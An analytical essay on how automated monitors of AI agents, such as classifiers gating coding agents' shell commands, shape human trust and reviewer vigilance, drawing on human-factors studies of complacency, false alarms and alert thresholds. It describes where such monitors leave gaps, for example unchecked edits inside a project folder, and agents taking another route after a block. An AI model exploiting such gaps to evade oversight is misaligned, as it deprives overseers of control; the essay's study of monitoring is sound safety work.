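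Suppose a chatbot gets one answer in ten wrong, and a filter removes 90% of the wrong answers and 1% of the right ones. About one in 90 of the remaining answers is wrong. A user who accurately tallied these answers would put the chatbot's error rate at about 1%, roughly a ninth of the true rate, mistaking the residual risk after filtering for the chatbot's own propensity to err.

Something similar probably happens with coding agents, which often find a safer route after a classifier blocks an action. A programmer who reads only the finished work sees only the safer route. After a few months, that programmer has a lot of experience with the agent and the classifier working together, but almost none with the agent alone.

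Visible error flags can also raise trust. In the user study reported in *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024), a language model's answers carried scores for how likely they were to be factual. Participants who had first rated the model's accuracy as low trusted it more after seeing that the scores correctly flagged its errors. An accurate flag is, if anything, evidence that the model makes errors, so it gives readers no reason to think the model errs less often. But it makes the model safer to use, because readers know which parts to doubt. The participants' trust in the model was most likely trust in the model with its flags.

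Some people also think better of an AI tool for having a check, before they have seen what the check finds. *UXer-AI Collaboration Process for Enhancing Trust* (2025) reports interviews about an AI tool that let users look up the source of a statement, have it double-checked or compare it with other answers. One participant said that tools without such functions seemed not to care whether their information was true. Another took the functions as a sign of concern for reliable data. These few impressions don't show how common or how large the effect is. But monitoring could plausibly improve people's opinion of an AI in this way, if they take the monitor as a sign of the maker's care. A monitor can also be a sign of trouble, as the case of the long-running model at OpenAI shows.

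### Experts who can check for themselves

People with good evidence of their own seem to give an automated checker less weight. In *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses*, Hugie, Irger and colleagues (2026) watched ten scientists analyse tissue images with Claude Science, Anthropic's scientific workbench. Its agent wrote and ran the analysis code, and a second AI model built into the product reviewed the work and gave written warnings of possible errors. All ten scientists brought their own data, and most had worked with this kind of data for years.

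The AI reviewer produced 400 messages over the ten sessions, but the researchers recorded only 18 occasions on which a participant consulted its checks. Thirteen of those were glances, four were close inspections, and in one the participant went ahead without inspecting the result.

Afterwards, the scientists rated how much each source of information increased their trust. The AI reviewer's checks averaged 3.11 out of 5, below the agent's explanations (3.90) and code (3.62). Each average comes from eight to ten people, not always the same ones. Nine people rated the AI reviewer, but only seven reported seeing its checks, so at least two may have rated the idea of the AI reviewer more than its work.

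All ten participants relied heavily on the tissue images themselves. One said, "With or without agents the verification always comes down to look at the image". When asked how willing they were to use an unchecked result at each of ten stages of their usual workflow, they gave the lowest possible rating 73 times out of 100.

Hugie and colleagues had no comparison group whose agent lacked the AI reviewer, so they can't show whether the reviewer raised trust in the agent. The modest ratings suggest that it didn't raise trust much. The scientists in their study could check the agent's cell boundaries against the cells themselves, while the people in the study by Irons and colleagues who had only an explanation could not look at the article. A programmer who knows the project well may resemble the scientists, and an administrator who never reads the code is more like the people with only an explanation.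 If so, a monitor raises trust most among the people who are least able to tell whether that trust is deserved.

### Announcing that a person has checked

Far more research exists on human supervisors than on automated monitors. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2023) cites 2021 research by Aoki suggesting that people initially trust an AI more if they hear that a human is in the loop, meaning that a person takes part in or watches over its decisions. Laux adds that this trust is misplaced, and may harm the people who hold it, if the oversight doesn't work.

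In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, a survey of psychological research, describes strong evidence that adding a human to an AI system makes people more willing to adopt it. Even a purely symbolic human role can make the AI seem more familiar. The evidence that human oversight reduces the risks is much more limited. People may therefore believe a system has become safer when its safety has hardly changed, which is the false assurance that worried Green.

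Whether an algorithmic supervisor would have this effect depends on why a human supervisor has it. Some of the reasons In-Mind lists apply only to people. A patient may expect a doctor to consider their circumstances, explain the diagnosis, change their mind when the patient objects, and take responsibility for the result. People don't expect this of a classifier that blocks shell commands. The belief that a supervisor will stop harmful outcomes also applies to automated monitors, and it may be stronger for a classifier that reads every command than for a tired human. The research on human supervisors probably overstates how strongly a patient or customer would react to hearing about an automated monitor. It is less useful for predicting the reactions of programmers, who mainly want to know whether a dangerous command will run.

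Another experiment put people in the role of the human in the loop. In *Putting a Human in the Loop*, on Oxford Law Blogs, Sele and Chugunova describe how 292 students at ETH Zurich predicted other people's scores in a maths test, choosing help from either a statistical model or other people's estimates. The researchers told the students that the two were equally accurate on average and gave them the typical size of the error. Students chose the model 66% of the time when they had to accept the estimate unchanged, and 7 percentage points more often when they could adjust it.

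The model was equally accurate in both conditions, and the students knew its average error in both, so their greater willingness to use it probably came from the hope of improving its estimates. Their adjustments made the predictions less accurate, and they were less likely to adjust an estimate with a large error than one with a small error. People may therefore use a system more without trusting it more. When a company reports that more people use an agent since it introduced a monitor, those people may think no better of the agent than before, but expect that somebody, perhaps they themselves, will catch its mistakes.

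A label on the finished product can work similarly. In *Verified, not generated*, Dang and Nguyen (2026) studied a first-year economics course in which an AI tool produced podcasts, question lists and study guides from the lecturer's materials. A graduate teaching assistant whom the students knew from tutorials checked everything and corrected it where necessary. Students then received the materials with the label "AI-generated and academically verified".

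In informal interviews and feedback, 36 students placed their trust in the teaching assistant. One said, "I don't trust an AI. But I do trust my GTA." This student judged the AI and the checked result almost entirely separately, with a low opinion of the AI's propensity and a high opinion of the result. Students reacted differently to the label. One had been listening for mistakes and relaxed after seeing it, while another said it had made them more critical and their questions deeper.

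The interviews can't show how large the effect was, because no student saw the same materials without the label. The researchers also worked from notes rather than recordings. Dang and Nguyen doubt that an unknown or anonymous checker would influence people as much, and a classifier is about as anonymous as a checker can be, so it might inspire less trust than the teaching assistant did. Or people might transfer their trust to the company that runs both the agent and the classifier, which would make the distinction the student drew so easily harder to keep. Dang and Nguyen also note that a label can keep reassuring people after the checking behind it has become cursory. A monitor can do the same if its hit rate has dropped since anyone last measured it.

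### What people read into silence

Most monitors flag a few cases and leave the rest unlabeled. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues studied a similar situation with news headlines and found what they called the *implied truth effect*. When some false headlines carry a warning, people find the unmarked false ones more believable than they would if there were no warnings at all. Readers apparently assume that someone would have flagged a false headline.

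That reasoning is sound if someone has checked the headline, just as silence from a monitor with a 90% hit rate lowers the risk almost tenfold in the Bayes example. But a missing warning can also mean that nobody checked. Fact-checkers review only a small part of the news, and a reader usually can't tell whether a headline without a warning passed their review or never received one.

Suppose that the 90% monitor examines only half of the commands, chosen at random. About 1 in 1,800 of the commands without an alert is then dangerous. The chance is still about 1 in 9,900 for a command that the monitor examined and passed, but it is 1 in 1,000 for one that it never examined, the same as if there were no monitor. A user who assumes that the monitor examined and passed every command without an alert underestimates the danger of the unexamined commands by a factor of about ten.

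How well the headline research applies therefore depends on how much the monitor covers. OpenAI's internal monitor read nearly all of the company's coding traffic, so when staff saw no alert, the monitor had nearly always looked and found nothing. In Claude Code's auto mode, the unexamined part is safer than in the example, because fixed rules exempt only mild or reversible actions from the classifier's check. But the programmer gets no alert for either a damaging edit inside the project folder, which the classifier doesn't check, or a shell command that it has checked and passed. A programmer who doesn't know the rules can't tell which of the two was checked.

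## Whether reviewers check less when a monitor has already checked

Reviewers who check less after a monitor has already checked are complacent only if the remaining risk warrants more checking than they do. We can estimate, at least roughly, how much checking that risk warrants.

### When another look is worth the trouble

Let p be the chance that a case is bad, given everything the reviewer knows about it, including the monitor's verdict. Let L be the loss if a bad case gets through, r the chance that the reviewer would catch it by looking, and c the cost of looking. Another look is worth the trouble when

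p × L × r > c

Suppose a dangerous command does $5,000 of damage, a programmer who reads one recognises the danger half the time, and reading each command takes about a minute of paid time, which costs $1. If there is no monitor and one command in 1,000 is dangerous, each reading saves $2.50 on average. If a monitor that catches 90% of dangerous commands has not flagged a command, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 1 in 9,900. Reading it then saves only about 25 cents on average, less than the reading costs, so the programmer should stop reading ordinary commands.

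In this example, a command is worth reading if the chance that it is dangerous is above 1 in 2,500. If the monitor catches only half of the dangerous commands, a command it doesn't flag still has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of being dangerous, so the programmer should keep reading. The programmer should also read a mass deletion on a shared server even if the better monitor has passed it, because the chance of danger is about 1 in 190 and reading it saves about $13 on average. If the damage were $50,000 instead of $5,000, every command would again be worth reading. A sensible programmer might therefore skip most commands but still open the list of branches before a large deletion.

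The 50% in this example has to be the programmer's hit rate on bad commands that the monitor has passed, which may well be the hardest to judge. If the programmer recognises only one in ten of them, reading a command that the weaker monitor hasn't flagged saves 25 cents instead of $1.25. Skipping the reading is then correct, but only because the programmer would probably have missed the problem anyway.

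The rule also leaves out what a reviewer learns about the monitor by reading the commands it passed. Suppose an update to the agent reduces the monitor's hit rate from 90% to 50%. Reading becomes worthwhile again, but a programmer who has stopped reading may not find this out until something goes wrong. The chance of noticing such a change can be reason enough to check some passed commands.

The psychologist Neville Moray applied similar reasoning to research on complacency. An operator with several instruments to watch can't look at all of them at once, so even one who divides attention optimally will miss some failures. A missed failure therefore doesn't prove complacency. Moray argued that a researcher must work out how often the operator ought to look at each instrument and show that the operator looked less often than that. Many experiments don't meet this standard because they record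 only what people missed.

### Searching circuit boards after a robot

*Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) compared people who inspected circuit boards alone with people who inspected boards that a robot had already checked. The boards were not the work of an AI, but the robot acted as a monitor and the participants as reviewers.

The analysis included 42 students, who each searched 320 images of circuit boards for cracked capacitors, scratches and soldering faults. The software blurred each image except inside a small square that the participant moved with the mouse. This let the researchers record how much of each board people uncovered and how long they searched.

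One group worked alone while a robot arm inspected other boards. The other group believed the robot had inspected their boards first and marked the defects in red. The researchers asked this group to find any defects the robot had missed and remove any wrong marks. In fact, the robot only moved as if inspecting the boards. Every defect was marked in the first three blocks of 80 boards, but five of the 24 defects in the last block were not.

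People working alone found 4.2 of those five defects on average, and people working after the robot found 3.3. Yet the second group did not seem to search less. Both groups uncovered around 90% of each board, and both sped up from about 19 seconds per board to about 11 with practice. The groups did not differ significantly in the area they uncovered, the time they took, how much effort they reported, how well they thought they had done, or how responsible they felt for the task.

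The evidence for a difference in defects found is weaker than it appears. The reported p-value of .029 appears to come from a one-sided test, which counts only a difference in the expected direction. A two-sided test would give about .067, above the usual threshold of .05. The researchers also advertised the two conditions as separate studies, one about working with robots and one about visual inspection, and they describe no random assignment. People who sign up to work with a robot may differ from people who sign up to inspect things. The comparison of search effort covers only the first three blocks, so it could have missed a drop in effort in the last block, where the robot failed.

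If the result is real, it doesn't fit well with the idea that people were sensibly saving time. Those working with the robot spent as long on each board as those working alone, at least while the robot was reliable, but they found fewer defects. They may have saved mental effort instead, and their experience with the robot gave them some reason to. By the end of the third block, it had marked all 72 defects it had come across. By the rule of thumb for clean records, its miss rate could still plausibly have been about 4%, but in the last block it was 21%.

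The robot still helped overall, as the delegation view would predict, because its marks added more correct detections than people's reduced attention lost. In the last block, its 19 correct marks and the 3.3 defects that people added make about 22 of the 24 defects, assuming people left the correct marks in place. People working alone found about 80% of defects over the whole experiment, or about 19 of every 24.

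### Looking without processing

Cymek and colleagues suggest that people kept moving the square over the boards but took in less of what it uncovered. They cite two earlier studies with similar results. In one, people working with an automated assistant called up the information that would have revealed an error, but missed the error and could not recall the information afterwards. In the other, most of the airline pilots looked at the display showing the autopilot's mode but did not notice that the mode was wrong for the situation.

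A programmer could do the same with a command. A log might record that the programmer opened the list of branches and kept it on the screen for ten seconds, but not whether they compared the names with what they had meant to delete. Reviewers may therefore pay less attention without changing the behaviour that is easiest to record.

Eye tracking has shown that people do search less in other settings. Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023), in *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, simulated a chocolate factory in which people looked for faulty bars in images of moulds. A simulated AI always told them whether it had found a fault, and in half of the experiment it also drew a box around the supposed fault. With the box, people decided faster, spent less time searching the rest of the mould and looked at the fault less often. This helped when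 the box was in the right place, but people made more errors when it marked an intact bar and the real fault was elsewhere.

Every participant was given the AI's verdict, so the experiment measured the effect of pointing to a location, not the effect of having an AI. People also differed widely in how they searched. But Müller and colleagues distinguish three ways any reviewer can miss a fault. The person may never have looked at it, may have looked without noticing it, or may have seen it and judged it acceptable. Counting misses doesn't show which of these happened, and each needs a different remedy.

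Like the box, a monitor that highlights one suspicious line in a long command could plausibly lead the programmer to read that line carefully and barely look at the others. But most monitors highlight nothing in the commands they pass, so the robot experiment, in which the missed defects were unmarked, is better evidence of how people review those commands.

### The complacency experiments

The best-known evidence that automation reduces checking comes from flight-simulator experiments in the early 1990s. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) reported an early version in which 24 adults did three tasks on one screen. They used a joystick to keep a target in the centre of a window, pumped fuel between tanks to hold the level steady, and supervised an automated system that monitored four gauges.

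The meters went wrong 16 times in every ten minutes. When the automation detected a fault, a red light came on and the computer corrected it. When the automation missed a fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, indicating that all was well, and the participant had ten seconds to spot the drifting pointer and press a key.

For some participants, the automation caught the same number of faults in every ten-minute period, either 14 or nine out of 16. For the others, it alternated between those two levels every ten minutes. Parasuraman and colleagues expected people to form an early, fixed opinion of a system that behaved consistently, and to keep a more open mind about one that didn't.

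People with the changeable system soon caught more than 80% of the faults that the automation missed. People with the constant system caught far fewer, and the gap widened over two hours. In the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the automation off without restoring manual instructions. The constant group improved but never matched the other group.

The results did not differ significantly between the constant system that missed two faults in ten minutes and the one that missed seven. This is hard to explain if people were looking as often as the danger warranted, because someone with seven faults to find should look more often than someone with two. But with 24 people divided among the conditions, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

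In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported two further experiments with 40 people, who each worked four half-hour sessions. After about 20 minutes, how well participants caught the automation's failures began to depend on whether its reliability was constant or changing. When their only task was to watch the meters, they caught failures very efficiently in both cases.

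That last result suggests that people looked away because something else needed their attention, not simply because the machine was reliable. Parasuraman and Manzey's review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) likewise concluded, for the field as a whole, that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. A programmer who starts an agent and then turns to other work has such competing tasks, but someone whose only job is to read escalated conversations does not, or not in the same way.

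By Moray's standard, the simulator experiments do not show that people checked the meters too little, so the participants may not have been complacent. In the 1992 version, the researchers told them to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel because the meters were automated. The researchers also said that the automation was not completely reliable and that participants must catch what it missed. They did not say how much performance on one task was worth giving up for another, so nobody can calculate how often a participant should have looked at the meters. The experiments do show that checking depends on how consistently a monitor behaves and on what else the person has to do.

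### Saving effort, sharing responsibility or losing attention

People might check less after a monitor has checked because they are saving effort, because they feel less responsible for the job, or because their attention fades when there is little to find. A reviewer who is saving effort needs accurate figures on how often the monitor fails, but those figures would do little for one who can't stay alert.

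*Social loafing* means putting less effort into a task as part of a team than one would alone. According to Cymek and colleagues' summary of the research, people in human teams loaf more when nobody can identify their own contribution, when they see little value in the task, when a partner performs well and when their work duplicates someone else's. Reviewing work that a good monitor has already checked can easily meet all of these conditions, including the first, because when nothing goes wrong, nobody can tell whether the reviewer was careful.

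Cymek and Manzey had found such loafing in 2022, in an experiment where two people checked the quality of chemical products one after the other. When the second person saw that the first made almost no errors, they checked less and less often and missed more of the remaining defects than people who worked alone. People who worked after the robot showed no such drop in their behaviour, and they said they felt as responsible as people who worked alone. This counts somewhat against diffusion of responsibility, the feeling that a duty shared with others is less one's own. But the students knew they were in an experiment, and a partition separated them from the robot, so they may have felt more closely observed, and less like members of a team, than a reviewer at work would.

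Loafing and saving effort overlap. In the inspection example, the programmer spends $1 worth of time, but the company probably pays most of the $5,000. If the programmer personally bears a tenth of the damage, reading a command that no monitor has checked saves them only 25 cents on average, so they will skip it even though the company would want them to read it. This looks like loafing to the company, but it is rational for the programmer. A monitor could widen this gap between their interests if the programmer expects people to blame the classifier after an accident.

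Fading vigilance, which Bainbridge discussed for people watching displays, can occur without a partner. Researchers have since found it in train operation, process control and the detection of computer intrusions. A monitor could make it worse by leaving fewer bad cases to find. In the robot experiment, people working alone had defects to find in every block, while those working with the robot checked 240 boards without an unmarked defect. Having no unmarked defects to find might dull anyone's attention, with or without a robot. The simulator result is some evidence against this, because people who only watched the meters stayed efficient, but they worked in half-hour sessions with several faults to find in each.

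To separate these explanations, researchers could first give people working alone three blocks of boards with no defects, then a fourth block with five. If these people miss as many defects as those checking after a robot, the rarity of defects explains the misses. To test for diffusion of responsibility, the researchers would keep the robot's record the same and tell half of the reviewers that a supervisor will see which defects each of them missed. To test whether reviewers are saving effort, they would vary the robot's miss rate, the penalty for a missed defect and the time each check takes. A reviewer who saves effort sensibly should check more when the miss rate or the penalty rises, and less when each check takes longer.

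The evidence supports only a rough conclusion. In the simulator, people clearly check less when they have competing work, which fits the idea that they are saving effort. But it seemed to make no difference to them whether the automation missed two faults or seven, which does not fit a precise version of that idea. The robot experiment suggests that people lost attention, since they kept up the outward effort, but it cannot show whether the cause was the robot or the lack of unmarked defects.

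### Programmers whose agents have passed the checks

Software projects have long had a kind of automated monitor called a test suite, a set of small programs that run the code and check whether the results are right. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied what people do when a coding agent's work has passed such tests. Each of the 36 participants completed six short Python programming tasks with an agent that wrote the code. The code was correct in two tasks, and in two it had a defect that made the tests fail, with a comment explaining the problem. In the other two it had a silent defect, which the tests did not detect. The researchers had told participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

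Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%). But in 65 of the 71 they did something beyond running the required tests, such as trying an example, rereading the requirements or asking the agent to check its work.

Most of the failures came after that point. In 23 cases people checked only in general terms, such as by rerunning the supplied example. In another five they tested a plausible risk that was not the actual problem. In 35 cases they produced evidence that exposed the defect, but five times they didn't recognise what it meant, and four times they recognised the defect but couldn't repair it.

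One task was to add up a club member's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Running the supplied example would not necessarily reveal this, and neither would testing a cancelled charge, though that is a sensible test. A programmer who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen that the balance was not zero. Reviewers can therefore run many checks and still miss an error because they check the wrong thing, so counting their checks would overstate how careful they were.

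The study cannot show that the passing tests caused this, since every task had tests. People might have found no more defects in code without tests. But some participants' comments suggest an effect. One reported running both sets of tests, "and when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct."

Participants had also been checking less than the risk warranted, but they had little way of knowing this. Half of the solutions that passed the tests on the first attempt were defective, far more than a working programmer would expect. One participant said the tasks "felt low stakes", which is a fair reason to check less. After the first three tasks, the researchers showed everyone how their solutions had done, and the share of silent defects that people fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. The share of people who did some extra checking stayed at about 91%, so the improvement came from better checks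 rather than more frequent ones. Practice may explain part of the improvement.

A failure that the tests caught also seemed to make participants more alert, but only briefly. When a silent defect came directly after a visible failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in only one of 11. Those 11 cases came from six people, and participants did no better overall on silent defects after a visible failure than before one. Dissanayake and colleagues call the finding suggestive, and the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim.

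For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers in the summer of 2025 about how they oversee agents in their own work. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked, and when they did, they mostly skimmed. They put more effort into setting limits beforehand, agreeing on a plan with the agent and reviewing the finished code.

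The developers used shortcuts to get through that review, including the two that Mitchell and colleagues describe, which are trusting the agent's plan and trusting passing tests. One developer thought that if people could guarantee the quality of the tests, they would no longer need to read the code at all. Others said this depends on how good the tests are. One gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed.

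Much of this is consistent with the inspection rule. A developer building a prototype let the agent "run wild", while another, whose code was part of a larger system, read and approved every line. Both were responding to how serious a mistake would be. The developers also gave agents small tasks, which reduces the need to watch them.

Their handling of unfamiliar code is more worrying. One developer said that when an agent used an unfamiliar software library, the only option was usually to trust the model. In the rule, r is low because the developer would not recognise an error, so checking is hardly worth the time. But p and L may be as high as ever, so the rule gives a reason to find another reviewer, not to relax. Programmers in the Python study were in a similar position. The six who rated themselves beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, while the seven who rated themselves advanced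 fixed 57%.

### What people can report about their own checking

Interviews like these are good evidence of what people intend and why, but poor evidence of how often they check or what they miss. A developer may describe a policy of reading every line but apply it less strictly at times, and can't report defects they didn't notice.

Confidence is an especially poor guide to whether a reviewer has caught a defect. In the Python study, participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they had missed a silent defect. Showing participants their earlier mistakes did not significantly change this. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful, averaging 4.1 when they had caught the defect and 3.5 when they had missed it.

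Those ratings reflected only changes within one person. When participants felt more thorough than usual, they had generally spent more time and run more code. But participants who gave themselves high ratings throughout were not measurably more thorough than those who gave themselves low ones. People seem to notice when they are making more effort, but they don't share a common scale for reporting it.

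In *Verification Without Distrust*, Pyae (2026) found no detectable link between trusting a chatbot and double-checking information. Pyae asked 153 people, most of them students who used chatbots daily, whether they generally trusted a chatbot's answers and whether they double-checked information before acting on it. About two-thirds said they double-checked. The correlation between trust and checking was .01 (95% confidence interval −.15 to .17), where −1 would mean that the most trusting people always checked least. This appears to contradict much of the thinking about trust and checking, because if trust replaces checking, people who trust more should check less.

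The result depends somewhat on five respondents who gave the same answer to all ten rating questions. Someone who ticks "agree" every time appears to be both trusting and careful, which pushes the correlation upwards. Without those five, the correlation was −.12, with an interval from −.28 to .04, which is still compatible with no link but also with a modest one in the expected direction. Pyae measured trust and checking with one question each, and imprecise measures tend to make real links look weaker.

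It is also unclear from the survey what people count as double-checking. Nearly all participants in the Python study could truthfully have said they double-checked, including most of those who missed the defect. Because the survey compares different people at one moment, it could also miss a drop in each person's checking as their trust grows. For example, a cautious person may trust chatbots little and check little because they use them only for trivial things, while an enthusiast may trust them more and check more because they use them for work.

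Pyae's survey doesn't show what a monitor would change, because its respondents used the chatbot without one. A company would learn little about how auto mode affects its programmers' checking by asking them only once, after auto mode had arrived, how carefully they check. It would be better to ask the same people before and after. Even then, their answers might not reflect a drop in scrutiny, since the students who checked after the robot reported as much effort as those who worked alone but found about one fewer defect on average.

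## How reviewers respond to a monitor's alerts, silence and mistakes

A monitor can err by flagging a harmless command or by passing a dangerous one. A programmer who has just dismissed a false alarm has some reason to be slower to believe the next alert, so false alarms should weaken compliance. Discovering a miss gives the programmer reason to look more often when the monitor is silent, which should weaken reliance.

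Joachim Meyer of Ben-Gurion University suggested separating these two responses in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001). Students did a visual detection task modelled on controlling a production plant, with a warning indicator that was more valid in some conditions than in others. They partly adjusted to how valid the warnings were, but kept responding to invalid ones until the end of the experiment. In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), Meyer analysed how people ought to respond and concluded that compliance should depend only on how often alerts are right, and reliance only on how often silence is right.

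In the Bayes example, an alert from the better monitor means about an 8% chance of danger. If the monitor's false-alarm rate rises from 1% to 10%, that chance falls below 1%, but the risk after silence rises only slightly, from about 1 in 9,900 to about 1 in 9,000. A reviewer who gets ten times as many false alarms should therefore trust the alerts much less but still trust silence about as much as before.

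When a monitor misses more dangerous commands, trusting its silence becomes riskier. Its alerts also become less informative, because a smaller share of the commands it flags are dangerous. Misses should therefore be more likely than false alarms to affect how reviewers respond to both alerts and silence, but in experiments it has mostly been false alarms that affected both.

### How false alarms can spoil silence too

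In *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, Dixon and Wickens (2006) ran two experiments with 32 and 24 participants, some licensed pilots. Participants flew a simulated drone, searched for targets and monitored the aircraft's systems with an automated aid. When the aid was unreliable, false alarms were associated with poorer detection of system failures, and misses with poorer performance on the other tasks. Dixon and Wickens concluded that compliance and reliance were relatively independent.

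The data contained hints that false alarms affected both, but the measures were too coarse to settle it. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley therefore designed a more sensitive test, described in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006), which *Human Factors* published the following year. Thirty-two students used a joystick to hold a drifting target in place while they monitored a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to combine a bar showing thousands with a needle showing hundreds, then work out whether the total was within a permitted range, such as 5,500 plus or minus 800.

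Each participant did 80 trials of 30 seconds, half of which contained a failure. One group had no aid. The researchers told the others whether their aid was perfect, prone to false alarms or prone to misses. These participants heard a synthetic voice when the aid detected a failure. Both imperfect aids were right in 60% of trials.

| | No aid | Perfect aid | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
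|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures the aid announced | none | 40 | 40 | 8 |
| False alarms | none | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| Failures the aid missed | none | 0 | 0 | 32 |
| Seconds to respond on trials with a true alert (same trials for the group without an aid) | 0.91 | 0.41 | 1.69 | 0.37 |
| Ability to tell failures from normal readings (d′, higher is better) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |

People with the miss-prone aid behaved much as they should under Meyer's analysis. They knew that its voice alerts were never wrong, and they responded to them as fast as people with the perfect aid. They didn't rely on its silence, and they caught 95% of the failures it missed. But the extra watching made their tracking worse and led them to report failures falsely on 18% of the normal trials.

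People with the false-alarm-prone aid took about four times as long to respond to a true alert as people with the perfect aid. This is the *cry-wolf effect*, in which people respond late or not at all to alerts because so many have been false. These participants mostly responded late. They confirmed 93% of true alerts and only 35% of false ones, so they were evidently checking the gauge before answering. But they were worse at telling failures from normal readings than people with no aid.

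The false-alarm group's behaviour before any alert is harder to justify. Their aid never missed a failure, so they could have ignored the gauge until the voice alert sounded. Yet their tracking error before alerts averaged 243, compared with 182 in the miss-prone group and between 98 and 131 in the other two. The difference between the two groups with imperfect aids was not significant, but the false-alarm group clearly tracked worse than the group with the perfect aid, so false alarms had damaged reliance as well as compliance.

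Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms could make people think an aid is bad overall, because false alarms are easy to notice while misses may never be noticed. They also consider whether people were reading the gauge early to be ready for the next alert. This would have been sensible, because the voice spoke in 72 of the 80 trials, always between five and twelve seconds after the start, so participants could expect to need a difficult reading almost at once. Claude Code's classifier wrongly flags 0.4% of ordinary commands, which gives programmers no such reason to prepare, so its false alarms may damage reliance less.

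*Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005) used eye tracking to measure how quickly 39 student pilots checked their gauges in a drone simulation. The pilots had either no aid, a perfect aid, one prone to false alarms, or one prone to misses. When they were busy inspecting a target, they first looked at the gauges 4.5 seconds after an alert from the perfect aid, 4 seconds after one from the miss-prone aid, and 16 seconds after one from the false-alarm-prone aid. Pilots with no aid took 19 seconds to look after a failure began, so alerts from the false-alarm-prone aid brought pilots to the gauges hardly any sooner than chance glances did.

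During these busy periods, unaided pilots detected 92% of the failures, compared with 58% for pilots with the miss-prone aid and 42% for those with the false-alarm-prone aid. When the pilots were less busy, every group detected all the failures. These percentages are based on only a handful of failures per pilot, but the size of the drop suggests that a poor monitor can be worse than none when the reviewer has other work to do.

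The false-alarm-prone aid produced only three false alarms (and one miss) around ten failures. That is fewer than most alarm systems produce, and perhaps too few for the pilots to learn to ignore it. But Wickens and colleagues had told the pilots which kind of error to expect, so some of the distrust probably came from the briefing. A company that tells its staff to expect a lot of false positives may cause part of the cry-wolf effect before the first alert arrives.

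Both of these experiments used aids that erred almost entirely in one direction. *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, 2012) tested cues that erred in both. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred grids of nine numbers. Before each image, a red cue predicted that the 3 was there or a green cue predicted that it wasn't. For half of the students, 90% of the red cues were right, and either 75% or 95% of the green ones were. The accuracy of the green cues made no significant difference to how these students responded to the red ones. For the other half, 90% of the green cues were right and the accuracy of the red ones varied. These students stopped using the green cues altogether when only 75% of the red ones were right.

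The students got feedback after every trial, and the green cue was as visible as the red one, so false alarms being easier to notice can't be the whole explanation. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may fear a miss more than a false alarm, and so stop relying on silence at the first sign of any error. They cite a 2010 experiment by Gérard and Manzey in which a few misses sharply reduced reliance, while compliance fell only after a larger drop in the accuracy of the alerts. In all four conditions of the experiment by Wiczorek and colleagues, the students would have done better by following the cue every time.

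In the gauge experiment, the false-alarm group looked more but still performed worse at both tasks. This is evidence against treating unreliable alerts as a crude cure for complacency, as some managers might.

### Choosing the threshold

Many monitors score how suspicious each case looks, and someone chooses the *threshold* above which the monitor raises an alert. Lowering the threshold catches more bad cases but also flags more harmless ones. The table shows the same monitor at two thresholds, checking 10,000 cases of which 10 are bad.

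| | High threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 70% | 90% |
| False-alarm rate | 0.5% | 3.5% |
| True alerts in the queue | 7 | 9 |
| False alerts in the queue | 50 | 350 |
| Bad cases passed in silence | 3 | 1 |
| Chance that an alert is real | about 1 in 8 | about 1 in 40 |

The lower threshold catches two more bad cases and adds 300 false alarms. It doesn't make the monitor any better at telling good cases from bad ones.

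If each alert takes five minutes to examine, the queue at the high threshold takes a little under five hours and the queue at the low threshold takes about thirty. In one eight-hour day, a reviewer can examine every alert in the first queue and find all seven bad cases, if they recognise each one. In the second queue, the reviewer can examine only 96 of 359 alerts. Taken in random order, those would contain between two and three of the nine bad cases on average. Lowering the threshold makes the monitor more sensitive, but the reviewer then finds less than half as many bad cases in a day.

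Staffing matters more here than psychology. Using the previous section's figures of $1 a minute for the reviewer's time, $5,000 for each bad case and an even chance of recognising it, the 302 extra alerts cost about $1,500 to examine and prevent about $5,000 of damage. The lower threshold is a good investment only if the company can find another 25 hours of careful attention, rather than adding the alerts to the same reviewers' existing workload.

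The cry-wolf effect makes the second outcome worse, because when only one alert in 40 is real, people may take less care even with the alerts they open. Responding more slowly to such alerts isn't always a mistake. But even at that rate, opening an alert in this example costs $5 and saves about $60 on average, so a reviewer who has time to spare and dismisses alerts unread is overreacting to the false ones.

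Designers can set a lower threshold for a gate like Claude Code's, whose refusals mostly go back to the agent, than for a monitor that sends its alerts to a person.

Another option is to show the reviewer how suspicious each case looks. The monitor in the table could label the 57 highest-scoring alerts "likely" and the other 302 "possible". About one in eight likely alerts would be real, compared with about one in 150 possible alerts. The reviewer with eight hours would read all the likely alerts first, then 39 of the others, and would find just over seven bad cases on average instead of two or three. Researchers call these graded warnings *likelihood alarms*. In laboratory work by Rebecca Wiczorek and Dietrich Manzey, people complied more with likelihood alarms than with ordinary two-state alarms, and performed better on both the alarm task and a second task they did alongside it.

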